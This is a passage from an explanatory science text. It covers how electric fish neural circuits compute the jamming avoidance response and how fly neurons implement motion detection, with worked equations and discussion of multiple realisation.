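A sign-selective cell in the torus receives signals from a limited area of skin, so its response can indicate the wrong sign of Df, just as the signals from a single area can. Recordings confirmed this, as some cells switched their preference between positive and negative Df when experimenters changed the orientation of the neighbour's field. Even a perfect recording of one such cell would therefore not reliably reveal the sign of Df.

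Heiligenberg compared the population of cells to a parliament in which members cast conflicting votes and the fish's behaviour follows the majority. In his analysis, some cells always give the wrong sign because timing information is transferred imperfectly, but the pooled activity of many cells, with receptive fields spread widely over the body, should always give the right one. The comparison goes back at least to *The jamming avoidance response in Eigenmannia revisited* (Heiligenberg, Matsubara and Baker, 1978), whose subtitle refers to a "neuronal democracy". Wagner and colleagues count this mechanism among the first well-described examples of population coding, in which the information lies in the joint activity of many neurons.

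The simplified calculation for two areas extends to the whole body. Let aᵢ be the relative strength of the neighbour's signal at area i, and suppose the brain compares each of n areas with every other. Then

contribution of area i = −πDf n aᵢ(aᵢ − ā)

total = −πDf × the sum of (aᵢ − aⱼ)² over all pairs of areas

where ā is the average strength over the body. Every area where the neighbour's signal is weaker than average gives the wrong sign, but the total is always right unless all the strengths are equal.

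This calculation can give the correct sign even when most areas are wrong. Suppose the neighbour's signal has a relative strength of 0.10 at one area and 0.02 at three others, for an average of 0.04. Leaving out the common factor −πDf, the first area contributes 0.0240 and each of the others contributes −0.0016. The total is 0.0192, which has the correct sign although three of the four areas have the wrong one. If the brain counted each area's sign equally, it would shift the frequency the wrong way.

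Pooling also improves precision. Carr and colleagues found that the fish responds to timing differences as small as 0.4 microseconds between parts of its body, far below the jitter of any midbrain neuron they measured. Higher-order cells in the torus can resolve differences of about 10 microseconds. Researchers could get close to the fish's threshold by averaging the activity of one of these cells for long enough, but this took much longer than the fish takes to respond, so the fish must combine many cells at once.

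Behavioural experiments support this explanation. When researchers confined the interference to a smaller region of the body, the fish needed larger timing differences to respond. With fewer receptors contributing, less of the jitter would cancel.

### More selective cells near the motor output

The torus and tectum send signals to the nucleus electrosensorius, which lies further forward in the brain. Its cells distinguish positive from negative Df better than those of the torus. The orientation of the neighbour's field can still change how strongly a cell distinguishes the two, but it never reverses the cell's preference. Some cells respond to foreign signals almost as weak as the weakest that affect the fish's behaviour. Their firing also follows the rise and fall of each beat less closely.

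Individual cells in this nucleus can still give ambiguous signals. Some respond best to frequency differences outside the 2 to 8 Hz range that drives the behaviour most strongly. A cell that prefers positive differences of 2 to 8 Hz may fire more for a negative difference in the same range than for a larger positive one, so a high firing rate does not always mean that the neighbour's frequency is higher.

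This ambiguity disappears in the small cells of the prepacemaker nucleus, which sends signals directly to the pacemaker. These cells fire faster when Df is negative and the fish raises its frequency, and slower when Df is positive and the fish lowers it. The size of their response depends on Df in nearly the same way as that of the behavioural response, and in many of these cells the orientation of the neighbour's field makes little difference. At this stage, firing no longer follows the beat, except at very small values of Df, where the fish's own discharge frequency also wavers with the beat.

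Some of these cells approach the fish's precision in timing, and like the fish they need input from a large area of skin to achieve it. This suggests that the pooling happens before or within the prepacemaker nucleus. Researchers inferred the route from the increase in reliability and sensitivity between successive structures. The torus projects to the nucleus electrosensorius, but researchers inferred that many sign-selective cells with different receptive fields converge on a single cell there mainly from how that cell responds.

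### Two pathways to the pacemaker

The nucleus electrosensorius is arranged according to what the fish will do, and it has no obvious map of the body. Applying the neurotransmitter glutamate to one part of it slowly raised the fish's discharge frequency, while applying glutamate to a part further down and forward slowly lowered it. Destroying the first part on both sides of the brain abolished the fish's ability to raise its frequency in response to jamming, and destroying the second abolished its ability to lower it.

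Metzner (1993), in *The jamming avoidance response in Eigenmannia is controlled by two separate motor pathways*, worked out how the two parts affect the pacemaker. The upper part excites the prepacemaker nucleus, which excites the pacemaker and speeds it up. The lower part inhibits the sublemniscal prepacemaker nucleus, a separate group of cells that constantly excites the pacemaker when the fish is at rest. Inhibiting these cells reduces that excitation and slows the pacemaker. The pathways also use different glutamate receptors, with AMPA receptors for increases in frequency and NMDA receptors for decreases. Lesions of the prepacemaker nucleus eliminate the increases, and lesions of the sublemniscal nucleus eliminate the decreases.

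Recordings had suggested that the prepacemaker nucleus both raised and lowered the fish's frequency, because the firing rate of a prepacemaker cell rises and falls with that frequency. In 1990 Heiligenberg's group still attributed the slowing of the pacemaker to a loss of excitation from this nucleus. But the prepacemaker's input to the pacemaker is normally quiet, so reducing it further could barely lower the frequency below its resting level. Metzner identified a second source of excitation that is active at rest, which the fish can reduce to lower its frequency. The earlier recordings were accurate, but a cell's firing can fall along with the discharge frequency without causing the fall.

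The behavioural rule gave no reason to expect this division into separate pathways. It requires the pacemaker to speed up or slow down depending on the sign of a total, and a single neuron could control this by firing above or below a steady rate. Other electric fish use these parts of the brain differently.

### What supports each part of the circuit

Recordings cover the whole route from the skin to the prepacemaker nucleus. They show which signals make a cell fire and how its selectivity compares with that of the fish, but not whether the cell contributes to jamming avoidance. The lateral map in the hindbrain illustrates this, as does *Sternopygus*, a related fish that has sign-selective neurons but no jamming avoidance response. Cells in the tectum of *Eigenmannia* also respond to some combinations of amplitude and timing whether a neighbour or a moving object produces them, and the tectum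 sends signals to several other parts of the brain.

Anatomy shows which cells can influence which others. It is most informative in the hindbrain and in layer 6 of the torus, where researchers examined identified synapses. It provides less support for the gating of amplitude by timing and for the pooling across the body, the steps that determine the sign of Df. Finding a synapse in the right place would not prove that it performs the proposed operation, because its strength and timing also matter.

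Stimulation and lesions provide causal evidence. Stimulation shows that activity at a site is enough to change the discharge frequency, although it bypasses the signals that normally activate the site. A lesion shows that the fish needs the site for a particular change. Neither method shows what the cells compute. If destroying part of the nucleus electrosensorius stops the fish from raising its frequency, the lesion may have removed cells that pool the evidence or cells that pass on a decision made elsewhere. Pooling is more likely, because recordings show that cells in this nucleus are more reliable than the cells that send it input.

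Even a complete set of such experiments would miss part of the circuit if they followed signals only from the skin towards the pacemaker, because the lateral line lobe also receives extensive input from higher parts of the brain. *Descending pathways increase sensory neural response heterogeneity to facilitate decoding and behavior* (2023) studied this feedback in *Apteronotus*, another electric fish, by recording from many cells in the lobe at once while the animal changed its discharge frequency. It reports that feedback makes the cells respond less alike, which makes their combined activity more useful for behaviour. E-units and I-units therefore do more than detect changes in amplitude in a fixed way, and their contribution may depend on activity elsewhere in the brain.

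### Phantom jamming

A fish that identified its neighbour's frequency and compared it with its own should ignore amplitude changes that no neighbour could have caused. A fish that relies on the circuit described here might respond to them, because anything that activates the right combination of cells could change its frequency. In *Behavioral responses to jamming and 'phantom' jamming stimuli in the weakly electric fish Eigenmannia*, Carlson and Kawasaki (2007) tested whether the fish mistakes other signals for jamming. They presented signals that varied in amplitude, in the timing between parts of the body, or in both, but without the combination that a neighbour produces.

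These signals also made the fish shift their frequencies. The shifts resembled normal jamming avoidance in their sensitivity, their time course and the modulation rates that were most effective. As Carlson and Kawasaki varied the depth of the amplitude or timing modulation, the size of the response changed smoothly between jamming and non-jamming signals. This fits better with a single graded mechanism that handles both than with one that responds only after detecting a neighbour.

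Some of the effective signals were close to what a fish would meet in nature. Amplitude changes that were random, brief or confined to part of the body could lower the discharge frequency, as could a resistive object moving through the electric field. A fish may therefore adjust its frequency as if to avoid a neighbour when none is present.

In its ideal form, the six-step procedure does not predict this. If the amplitude changes but the timing does not, no area leads or lags, so the frequency should not shift. The receptors may explain why it does. Some T fibres fire slightly earlier in the cycle when the amplitude rises, so a change in amplitude can look like a change in timing. Spherical cells remove much of this error, but some of it may get through. In a paper published the year before, the same two researchers had attributed the fish's failure to perceive the two features independently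 to ambiguous signals in the receptor fibres.

This does not immediately explain why the frequency falls. If firing becomes earlier exactly in step with the amplitude, the false lead is greatest when the amplitude peaks, whereas the timing shift caused by a real neighbour is greatest a quarter of a beat before or after the peak. In the simplified calculation, the false lead raises the frequency while the amplitude rises above its average and lowers it by the same amount while the amplitude falls back, so it has no net effect. The direction of the real response must depend on something the calculation omits, such as a delay in one pathway or the way P fibres adapt. Phantom jamming is good evidence that the fish uses imperfect measurements of amplitude and timing, but it does not confirm every detail of the proposed circuit.

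Recordings from receptors also led researchers to predict that the fish would respond to signals near certain multiples of its own frequency. According to *Beat encoding at mistuned octaves within single electrosensory neurons* (2023), P fibres respond similarly to signals slightly below the fish's own frequency and slightly below those multiples, differing mainly in how deeply their firing rate rises and falls. A fish at 600 Hz would therefore have difficulty telling a 595 Hz signal from one at 1,195 Hz. The researchers tested five fish with signals 5 Hz below one to five times each fish's own frequency. All five raised their frequencies when the signal was near one, two or three times their own. None responded near four times, and some shifted by less than 1 Hz near five times. The sizes of the shifts roughly matched a prediction from a simple model of how the receptors transform the signal.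 Someone who knew only that the fish responds to frequency differences of a few hertz would have had no reason to test a signal near twice its frequency.

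## One algorithm in differently built brains

A cash register and a child with a pencil can follow the same algorithm, but both got it from people. Electric fish offer a rare chance to find out whether brains that evolved separately ever arrive at the same algorithm. *Gymnarchus niloticus*, an African fish, produces a steady discharge in the same frequency range as *Eigenmannia*, and it also shifts its frequency away from a neighbour's. The two fish are only distantly related, and each lineage seems to have evolved its electric organ and electric sense independently. *Comparable Ages for the Independent Origins of Electrogenesis* lists other resemblances between the African and South American groups, including body shape, swimming style and nocturnal habits.

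Kawasaki repeated on *Gymnarchus* the main behavioural tests that Heiligenberg's group had devised for *Eigenmannia*. In 1996 Kawasaki listed four features that the two procedures share:

1. Neither fish uses its pacemaker to find the sign of Df.
2. Both fish use the order in which the amplitude and timing of the combined signal change.
3. Both measure timing by comparing areas of skin.
4. Both add up results from the whole body, with more weight on areas where the amplitude varies more.

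Kawasaki calls the two sets of rules identical. They match on these four points, but the points don't specify every detail, such as the exact operation that combines amplitude with timing. Response strength also varies with Df slightly differently in the two fish. Most *Gymnarchus* respond best to a difference of 2 Hz, which is at the low end of the best range for *Eigenmannia*.

### Two places for the same comparison

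*Gymnarchus* compares timing in the hindbrain. Receptor fibres that fire once per cycle split as they enter it. One branch runs straight to the electrosensory lateral line lobe, and the other contacts a giant cell, which sends the timing of its own patch of skin to the lobe on both sides of the brain.

Kawasaki describes recordings from neurons in the lobe that respond to the difference between the two signals. The experimenters placed a fish in a chamber that isolated its head electrically from its trunk. They shifted the timing of the head signal back and forth by 70 microseconds once a second and kept the trunk signal steady, and one neuron fired when the head signal came early. When they instead shifted the trunk signal and kept the head signal steady, the same neuron fired when the trunk signal came late. It did not respond when both signals shifted together.

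In *Eigenmannia*, the hindbrain only passes the timing on, and the comparison takes place in the midbrain. Yet the two circuits have much the same layout:

| | *Gymnarchus* | *Eigenmannia* |
|---|---|---|
| Site of the comparison | Electrosensory lateral line lobe, hindbrain | Layer 6 of the torus semicircularis, midbrain |
| Direct input | Receptor fibres | Spherical cells, which relay the receptor fibres |
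| Indirect input | Giant cells | Giant cells |
| Comparing cell | Ovoidal cell, with one input of each kind | Small cell, with several direct inputs and one indirect input |

In both fish, the giant cells have no dendrites and their axons branch widely. Kawasaki (2009), in *Evolution of Time-Coding Systems in Weakly Electric Fishes*, reports that each ovoidal cell in *Gymnarchus* has only two synapses, both enormous. The one from the giant cell covers about 85% of the cell body, and the one from the receptor fibre covers almost all of the cell's only dendrite. Researchers presume from this anatomy that ovoidal cells make the timing comparison, but the recordings of timing differences come from the pyramidal cells that ovoidal cells appear to drive.

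The circuit's location does not simply follow ancestry. *Brienomyrus*, a relative of *Gymnarchus* that emits brief separate pulses, has a circuit with the same direct and indirect paths, but it is in a midbrain area that corresponds to the one *Eigenmannia* uses. *Brienomyrus* also uses the circuit for a different purpose, to measure the length of a neighbour's pulse, which depends on the neighbour's species and often on its sex. Its receptors respond only to current flowing into the body, so those on one side mark the start of the pulse and those on the other side mark its end. The interval between them gives the pulse's length. From the layout alone, an anatomist could reasonably guess that the circuit compares times, but could not tell whether the fish uses it to avoid jamming or to find a mate.

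### How open the algorithm leaves the hardware

The fish support the claim that an algorithm does not determine its hardware, but less strongly than the difference between hindbrain and midbrain suggests. The algorithm does not determine where in the brain the comparison happens, but it may allow few workable circuit designs, because a cell can compare times to within microseconds only if its inputs preserve them that precisely. All three fish have thick, fast axons and cells without dendrites, which help preserve timing. Three fish are too few to show that no other design would work, particularly since their circuits all consist of the same general kinds of vertebrate neuron.

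Whether this counts as multiple realisation depends on how one classifies the parts. *Functional kinds in the special sciences* (2020) requires the different realisers to belong to distinct kinds under some independent classification. The two comparison circuits are distinct kinds if classified by location, since one is in the hindbrain and the other in the midbrain, but a classification by wiring would put them close together. The brains also resemble each other in their proportions. *Convergent mosaic brain evolution* compared 32 species and found strikingly similar shifts in the relative sizes of brain regions in the two groups of electric fish.

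Philosophers disagree about whether such cases show multiple realisation. Keeley (2000), in *Shocking Lessons from Electric Fish*, treats jamming avoidance in three genera as a concrete example. *On multiple realization* (2017), a post on the Blog of the APA, argues more generally that the evidence from convergent evolution often falls well short of a definitive case. The sceptics have a point about the timing comparison, because the clearest difference there is the circuit's location.

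Both fish then combine timing with amplitude in the midbrain. In *Nonlinear response properties of combination-sensitive electrosensory neurons*, Carlson and Kawasaki (2004) found that the amplitude and timing pathways of *Gymnarchus* converge there on neurons often selective for the sign of Df. Their later recordings from inside these cells show how the selectivity could arise. Suppose a cell receives one input that peaks while the amplitude is falling and another that peaks while the patch leads. If the neighbour's frequency is higher, the two peaks coincide and add. If it is lower, one input peaks when the other is at its lowest, and they largely cancel.

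The cell has to respond disproportionately to large totals, because the average input over a whole beat is the same in both cases and addition alone could not distinguish them. The recordings showed that a voltage-sensitive process in the cell's membrane boosts coinciding inputs. This comes close to multiplication, since the square of a sum, (x + y)² = x² + y² + 2xy, contains the product of the two inputs.

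Kawasaki considers the mechanism in *Eigenmannia* similar to that in *Gymnarchus*, although selective neurons are relatively scarce in the midbrain of *Eigenmannia* and abundant in that of *Gymnarchus*. Heiligenberg's group inferred that *Eigenmannia* instead uses timing to gate amplitude. If so, the two fish share an algorithm only when it is described so coarsely that both operations count as "combining".

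Heiligenberg pointed out in 1989 that the barn owl also processes amplitude and timing separately. In the fish the separation begins with two types of receptor, whereas each nerve fibre from the owl's ear carries both kinds of information and branches to two nuclei. Cells in the nucleus angularis follow loudness and lose almost all information about timing, while cells in the nucleus magnocellularis preserve timing and fire at a rate that does not depend on loudness. The two pathways stay separate as far as the midbrain. The nucleus laminaris compares timing between the two ears, much as layer 6 of the torus compares timing between areas of skin in *Eigenmannia*.

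### The simpler solution that neither fish uses

It is surprising that two lineages arrived at this procedure, because the pacemaker offers an easier one. Suppose the brain could measure the timing at each patch of skin against the pacemaker. In the simplified calculation used earlier, the lead at area i would be aᵢ sin(2πDf t), with no need to subtract the lead at another area. Multiplying it by the rate of change of the amplitude and averaging over a beat gives

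contribution of area i = −πDf aᵢ²

With an internal clock, every area would give the correct sign wherever the neighbour was, so a single area would be enough. For the two areas with relative strengths of 0.10 and 0.04, and leaving out the common factor −πDf, the contributions would be 0.0100 and 0.0016. Their total of 0.0116 is more than three times the 0.0036 obtained by comparing the areas with each other.

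Relatives of *Gymnarchus* have such a clock. In *Gnathonemus*, a related African fish that emits pulses, the nucleus that triggers each pulse also sends a copy of the command, called a corollary discharge, to sensory areas. *A History of Corollary Discharge* describes how this copy inhibits signals from the receptors used for communication and enhances signals from those used for active sensing. The inhibition prevents the fish from mistaking its own pulses for a neighbour's.

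These fish also seem to use the copy to measure time. Some of their receptors fire sooner when the signal is stronger, so the delay between each command and the receptors' firing indicates the signal's strength. Kawasaki cites an experiment in which fish reacted to an earlier pulse just as they did to a stronger one. They reacted to neither change if the pulse arrived when no corollary discharge was due.

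*Gymnarchus* may once have had the wiring for a corollary discharge. Its pacemaker signals pass through a pair of relay nuclei that *Eigenmannia* lacks and that seem unnecessary for driving the electric organ. In *Gnathonemus*, a similar pair distributes the corollary discharge. Kawasaki suggests that *Gymnarchus* lost this function but kept part of the pathway, though researchers have not examined enough early branches of the African group to be sure.

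Gary Rose, who had worked on the *Eigenmannia* circuit with Heiligenberg, considered two explanations for the shared procedure. It might work better than the alternatives, or the fish might already have had most of the machinery for it. He favoured the second. An electric fish needs to detect changes in amplitude and timing even when it has no neighbours, because an object that resists current alters the amplitude of the signal at the skin, and an object that stores charge also delays the signal. A neighbour's discharge also disturbs both amplitude and timing.

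The fish's extreme sensitivity fits this explanation. Both species shift their frequency in the right direction when the amplitude varies by only about 0.02% and the timing by 100 to 300 nanoseconds. But these frequency shifts are so small and slow that they would hardly reduce the jamming, so it is hard to see how jamming avoidance could have favoured such precision. Locating objects could have favoured it, because the strength of the fish's field falls with the cube of distance, and a fish that senses smaller disturbances can find things further away.

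### Fish with only part of the response

More direct evidence comes from *Sternopygus*, which belongs to an early branch of the South American group. It does not shift its frequency when a neighbour's is close, and jamming hardly impairs its ability to sense objects. Rose and a colleague nevertheless showed that it can tell whether another signal is higher or lower than its own. The fish tends to follow the tube it shelters in when the tube moves. The experimenters played a signal above or below the fish's frequency just before moving the tube, one way for higher signals and the other way for lower ones. After training, the fish swam in the corresponding direction when they played the signal without moving the tube.

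*Sternopygus* also has neurons selective for the sign of Df, both in the torus and in the nucleus electrosensorius. Stimulating its prepacemaker nuclei changes its discharge, so it has a motor pathway too. It seems to lack the connection between these neurons and the motor pathway. Applying glutamate to the nucleus electrosensorius changes the discharge frequency of *Eigenmannia*, but it did not change that of *Sternopygus*, according to results that Rose described in 2004 as unpublished. He suggested that the ability to tell higher from lower frequencies originally helped fish to locate objects and interact with one another. Male *Sternopygus*, for example, raise their frequency in response to females.

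On this account, the more complicated procedure may have required the smaller change to the brain. Consulting the pacemaker involves fewer steps, but it requires axons from the pacemaker to the sensory areas, and no South American electric fish is known to have them. A fish that already combined amplitude with timing only needed to connect the result to its pacemaker. Anyone who assumed the simplest algorithm would have wrongly predicted that both *Eigenmannia* and *Gymnarchus* consult the pacemaker. This account is compatible with Rose's other explanation, because a procedure can require little change to the brain and also work better than the alternatives.

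*Sternopygus* is a living species, not an ancestor, so its ancestors might have avoided jamming and it lost the ability. Rose answers this objection with *Apteronotus*, a close relative of *Eigenmannia* that can respond to jamming only by raising its frequency. *Eigenmannia* raises its frequency through the prepacemaker nucleus and uses the sublemniscal prepacemaker nucleus only to lower it. In *Motor control of the jamming avoidance response of Apteronotus leptorhynchus*, Heiligenberg, Wong, Metzner and colleagues (1996) found that the sublemniscal nucleus of *Apteronotus* is completely inhibited at rest. When the inhibition lifts, the nucleus excites the pacemaker and the frequency rises. Further inhibition has no effect, so the fish cannot go below its resting frequency.

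Rose inferred from this difference that the South American families evolved jamming avoidance separately, each connecting old sensory machinery to the pacemaker in its own way. This is plausible but uncertain, since the motor pathway could also have changed after a common ancestor had evolved the response. The two motor pathways are still a more convincing example of multiple realisation than the two timing circuits, because the fish raise their frequencies through different nuclei, one by adding excitation and the other by removing inhibition. The difference also shows that it is risky to assume that a circuit found in one species exists in another. Destroying the prepacemaker nucleus prevents *Eigenmannia* from raising its frequency, but the same lesion leaves jamming avoidance intact in *Apteronotus*.

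## How insects detect motion, and how the neurons corrected the model

Heiligenberg's group had to infer how *Eigenmannia* combines amplitude with timing, without seeing the synapses involved. Research on insect vision also began with a rule that explained behaviour, but in the fruit fly *Drosophila*, researchers can silence one type of neuron at a time, record from it and trace its synapses. They have used these methods to check the rule against the cells that carry it out, and have had to change parts of the rule as a result.

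An insect's compound eye consists of many small facets, each with its own lens and light-sensitive cells. When a bright bar crosses a facet, those cells respond the same way whether the bar is moving left or right. To determine which way an image is moving, the brain therefore has to compare signals from at least two points over time.

### From walking beetles to a detector

Bernhard Hassenstein and Werner Reichardt proposed a solution in 1956, after studying how the beetle *Chlorophanus viridis* turns when its surroundings move. Many insects turn with a moving scene. This reaction, called the optomotor response, helps them hold a straight course. The beetle walked on a spherical Y-maze, a lightweight globe of forking paths that rolled beneath its feet. Its choices of left or right at each fork showed how strongly a moving pattern made it turn. Wagner and colleagues date the quantitative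 study of insect motion vision to these experiments.

Hassenstein and Reichardt explained the turning with what is now known as the correlation detector. According to Borst, Haag and Mauss (2019), in *How fly neurons compute the direction of visual motion*, the idea was that the beetle has many hundreds of these detectors, which together cover its visual field and each measure motion at one place. Let A(t) and B(t) be the signals from two neighbouring facets, with B to the right of A. The output of the detector is

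R(t) = A(t − τ) B(t) − A(t) B(t − τ)

where τ is a short delay. An edge moving to the right reaches A first. If it then takes a time τ to reach B, the delayed signal from A coincides with the direct signal from B, and their product is large. In the other half of the detector the two signals miss each other, so R is positive. An edge moving to the left makes R negative. If the whole scene flickers, A and B change together, and the two equal products cancel.

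If A and B measure brightness relative to the average, their product is positive for two brightenings or two darkenings. A brightening at A followed by a darkening at B gives a negative product, so the detector signals motion in the wrong direction. People experience a similar illusion, called reverse phi, when a moving pattern reverses its contrast every other frame.

The detector needs multiplication or some other nonlinear step because a simple sum would have the same average for both directions of motion. The neurons that combine amplitude with timing in *Gymnarchus* need a nonlinear step for the same reason.

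### What the detector predicts

The predictions are clearest for gratings, which are regular patterns of light and dark stripes. Suppose a grating with a wavelength of λ degrees moves to the right at v degrees per second. The brightness at each facet rises and falls v/λ times a second. This is the temporal frequency f, and ω = 2πf. If neighbouring facets point in directions that differ by an angle Δφ, their signals, measured from the average brightness, are

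A(t) = cos(ωt)

B(t) = cos(ωt − 2πΔφ/λ)

A neuron is unlikely to store a signal and release it unchanged after a fixed time. A first-order low-pass filter is a more realistic source of delay. It follows its input sluggishly, as a thermometer follows the temperature of a bath. A filter with time constant τ turns cos(ωt) into a smaller and later wave:

cos(ωt − θ) / √(1 + ω²τ²), where tan θ = ωτ

The average product of two cosine waves with the same frequency is half the product of their amplitudes times the cosine of the phase difference between them. That difference is 2πΔφ/λ − θ in one half of the detector and 2πΔφ/λ + θ in the other. Subtracting one average from the other gives

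mean R = [cos(2πΔφ/λ − θ) − cos(2πΔφ/λ + θ)] / (2√(1 + ω²τ²))

= sin(2πΔφ/λ) sin θ / √(1 + ω²τ²)

Since sin θ = ωτ/√(1 + ω²τ²), this becomes

mean R = sin(2πΔφ/λ) · ωτ/(1 + ω²τ²)

The sine depends only on the width of the stripes, and the fraction depends only on the temporal frequency. The fraction is largest when ωτ = 1, so with a time constant of 50 milliseconds, the best temporal frequency is 1/(2π × 0.05), or about 3.2 Hz. The best speed is this frequency times the wavelength, or about 64 degrees per second for a 20-degree grating and 127 for a 40-degree one.

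The detector therefore measures speed poorly. Its output falls above the speed that gives the strongest response, so a 20-degree grating gives the same output at 32 degrees per second as at 127. Very fine stripes should seem to move backwards, because the sine is negative when the wavelength is between one and two facet spacings. In *Drosophila* the spacing is about 4.8 degrees, so an 8-degree grating should have this effect, although the blur of the fly's lenses would weaken it.

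An experimenter can test these predictions by surrounding an insect with narrow or wide stripes, moving them at different speeds, and measuring how strongly the insect turns. If the insect responded to speed itself, it would turn most strongly at the same stripe speed for both widths. If it used correlation detectors, doubling the width of the stripes would double the speed at which it turned most strongly.

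The detector explains optomotor turning well. Much of the evidence came from *Drosophila* and larger flies, and *Nonlinear circuits for naturalistic visual motion estimation* states that the detector accurately predicts a wide range of their behavioural and neural responses. Other visual behaviour fits less well. A bee flying down a corridor keeps to the middle by comparing how fast the two walls seem to pass, and this response depends mostly on angular speed. *A Model for an Angular Velocity-Tuned Motion Detector* explains the response by combining the outputs of correlation detectors that have different delays, so no new kind of detector is needed. The insect's brain might use the same local signals in several ways, and a single behaviour can reveal only one of them.

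### Enhancement or suppression

In 1965 Horace Barlow and William Levick proposed a different detector to explain recordings from direction-selective cells in the rabbit retina. Like half of a correlation detector, it has one delayed and one direct input, but the delayed signal suppresses the direct one instead of multiplying it.

A direction-selective cell responds most strongly to motion in its preferred direction, and the opposite direction is called its null direction. In the Barlow-Levick detector, an edge moving in the null direction reaches the delayed input first, and the delayed signal arrives in time to cancel the response to the direct input. An edge moving in the preferred direction reaches the direct input first, so it triggers a response before the suppression arrives. In the correlation detector, the delayed input is on the other side, so an edge moving in the preferred direction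 reaches it first, and the delayed signal enhances the response to the direct input.

Haag, Mishra and Borst (2017), in *A common directional tuning mechanism of Drosophila motion-sensing neurons*, point out that both detectors predict identical responses to smoothly moving gratings. Experiments with moving stripes therefore cannot distinguish them, however carefully anyone measures the turning. A pair of flashes can. The experimenter flashes two neighbouring spots separately, adds the responses, and compares the total with the response to the same flashes in sequence:

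| | Sequence in the preferred direction | Sequence in the null direction |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancement only | Larger than the sum | Equal to the sum |
| Suppression only | Equal to the sum | Smaller than the sum |

This test works best on the cells that first detect direction, because later cells combine the outputs of many detectors. Finding those first cells took about half a century.

### The cells that first detect direction

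In the 1970s, researchers found large neurons deep in the fly's visual system that behave like the output of a correlation detector. Motion in one direction excites these neurons, called tangential cells, and motion in the opposite direction inhibits them. Their responses vary with temporal frequency and contrast as a correlation detector's would. But each cell collects signals from a large part of the visual field, so the local detectors had to be somewhere between the eye and the tangential cells.

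The neurons in between form repeating columns, each handling one point in the scene. A single column of the medulla, the second main stage of visual processing, contains more than 60 types of cell. Anatomists had drawn most of them, but their responses remained unknown because the cells were too small for ordinary electrodes. Genetic methods now let researchers study these cells. By crossing two lines of flies, they can make a chosen type of neuron produce a protein that blocks its output, or one that glows when calcium enters the active cell.

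The fly processes brightening and darkening separately. Blocking cells called L1 reduced the tangential cells' responses to brightening, and blocking L2 reduced their responses to darkening. The ON pathway runs from L1 to T4 cells, which respond to moving bright edges. The OFF pathway runs from L2 and other cells to T5 cells, which respond to moving dark edges. Each column has four types of T4 cell and four of T5, which prefer roughly front-to-back, back-to-front, upward and downward motion. None of the cells that supply them from earlier stages is direction-selective, so direction selectivity first appears in T4 and T5.

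Tethered flies with both T4 and T5 cells blocked lose the optomotor response completely. Blocking T4 alone removes the turning response to bright edges, and blocking T5 alone removes the response to dark ones. Flies with both types blocked also fail to land or take avoiding action when an object approaches. Like the lesions in electric fish, these experiments do not show how the cells work.

Separate pathways also remove a difficulty with the original model. A neuron that multiplied signed signals would have to respond the same way to two darkenings as to two brightenings. Instead, T4 can combine brightenings and T5 can combine darkenings. Recordings from tangential cells supported this arrangement, showing clear responses to pairs of brief bright pulses and pairs of brief dark pulses, but none to mixed pairs.

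Longer-lasting changes in brightness complicated this result. When the first spot stayed bright and the second then darkened, the tangential cells responded as if the motion were reversed, as the original detector predicts. Borst and colleagues explain that simulations with separate pathways can also produce this reversal, because the cells before T4 and T5 keep signalling the brightness for a while after it changes. They also cite calcium recordings from T4 and T5 cells which suggest that brightening and darkening interact there, though not by signed multiplication. The reversed response is therefore not enough to determine whether the two pathways are separate.

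### Two mechanisms in one cell

Haag, Arenz and colleagues (2016), in *Complementary mechanisms create direction selectivity in the fly*, used pairs of flashes to test single T4 cells that prefer upward motion. They shone light out through the eye from inside the fly's head, which made the grid of visual columns visible through a microscope. This let them align a spot of light with one column at a time, with a precision close to the limit set by the fly's optics. Each flash lasted 472 milliseconds, and they measured the cell's response with a calcium indicator.

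When flashes at three neighbouring columns moved upward, the cell responded more strongly than the sum of its responses to the separate flashes, and when they moved downward, it responded less strongly than that sum. Haag and colleagues also tested pairs of columns at different heights in 15 cells from 11 flies. The lowest pair produced only enhancement, the highest only suppression, and the middle pair both. A T4 cell thus has a correlation-type mechanism on the side where preferred motion enters its receptive field and a Barlow-Levick mechanism on the side where null motion enters.

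To reproduce this, they built a model with three inputs. The central input D is fast, and low-pass filters delay an enhancing input E on one side and a suppressing input S on the other. The output is

R = (1 + 5E)(1 + 5D) / (1 + 10S)

With no input, the output is 1. If a flash makes D equal to 1 while the other inputs are zero, the output is 6. If an earlier flash on the enhancing side has also left a delayed signal of 0.5, the output rises to 3.5 × 6, or 21. If the earlier flash was on the suppressing side instead, the output is 6/6, or 1, the same as with no input.

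Stimulus size affects which mechanism appears in T4 cells. When Haag and colleagues flashed a bar 180 degrees wide, the cells barely responded, which left little to suppress, so they saw only enhancement. With bars of 4.5 by 3 degrees, they saw both enhancement and suppression. Someone who used only wide bars could easily have concluded that T4 cells rely on enhancement alone.

In 2017, Haag and colleagues found both enhancement and suppression in all four types of T4 and T5 cells. T5 cells needed larger stimuli than T4 cells to show both. In upward-preferring T5 cells, dark spots 5 degrees across produced suppression but little or no enhancement, while spots 8 degrees across produced both.

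### The wiring of a T4 cell

If T4 cells have three kinds of input, their connections should show which neurons provide them. Takemura, Nern and colleagues (2017), in *The comprehensive connectome of a neural substrate for ‘ON’ motion detection*, traced these inputs using a connectome, a map of the neurons in a piece of tissue and the synapses between them. They repeatedly shaved the surface off a fly's brain with a beam of ions, photographed each new surface with an electron microscope, and reconstructed seven neighbouring columns from the images. Software did part of the tracing, but people spent about 10,000 hours marking synapses and correcting the shapes of cells.

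Each T4 cell receives more than 200 synapses, and eight types of cell supply over 96% of them. The most important inputs for detecting direction lie along the dendrite in this order:

| Input cells | Share of synapses | Position on the dendrite | Transmitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mi9 | 13.3% | Tips, which preferred motion reaches first | Glutamate |
| Mi1 and Tm3 | 51.1% | Middle | Acetylcholine |
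| Mi4 and C3 | 10.3% | Base, which preferred motion reaches last | GABA |

Takemura and colleagues inferred the transmitters mainly by labelling proteins in the cells. Acetylcholine normally excites a fly neuron and GABA inhibits it, while glutamate can do either, depending on the receptor. A large inhibitory neuron called CT1 also contacts the base of each T4 cell's dendrite. The tips of the dendrite also receive input from other T4 cells with the same preferred direction. But when Haag and colleagues blocked the output of T4 and T5 cells, the cells remained just as direction-selective.

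This map corrected an earlier connectome. In 2013, researchers traced a single column in detail and proposed that Mi1 and Tm3, the two largest inputs, were the two arms of the detector, because these cells seemed to receive signals from slightly different points in the scene. Takemura and colleagues could not reproduce this offset, but they could not rule it out because many of the Tm3 cells extended beyond the imaged tissue. The earlier study had found only a few synapses from Mi4, Mi9 and C3, because most of these synapses lie at the edges of the dendrite, outside that column.

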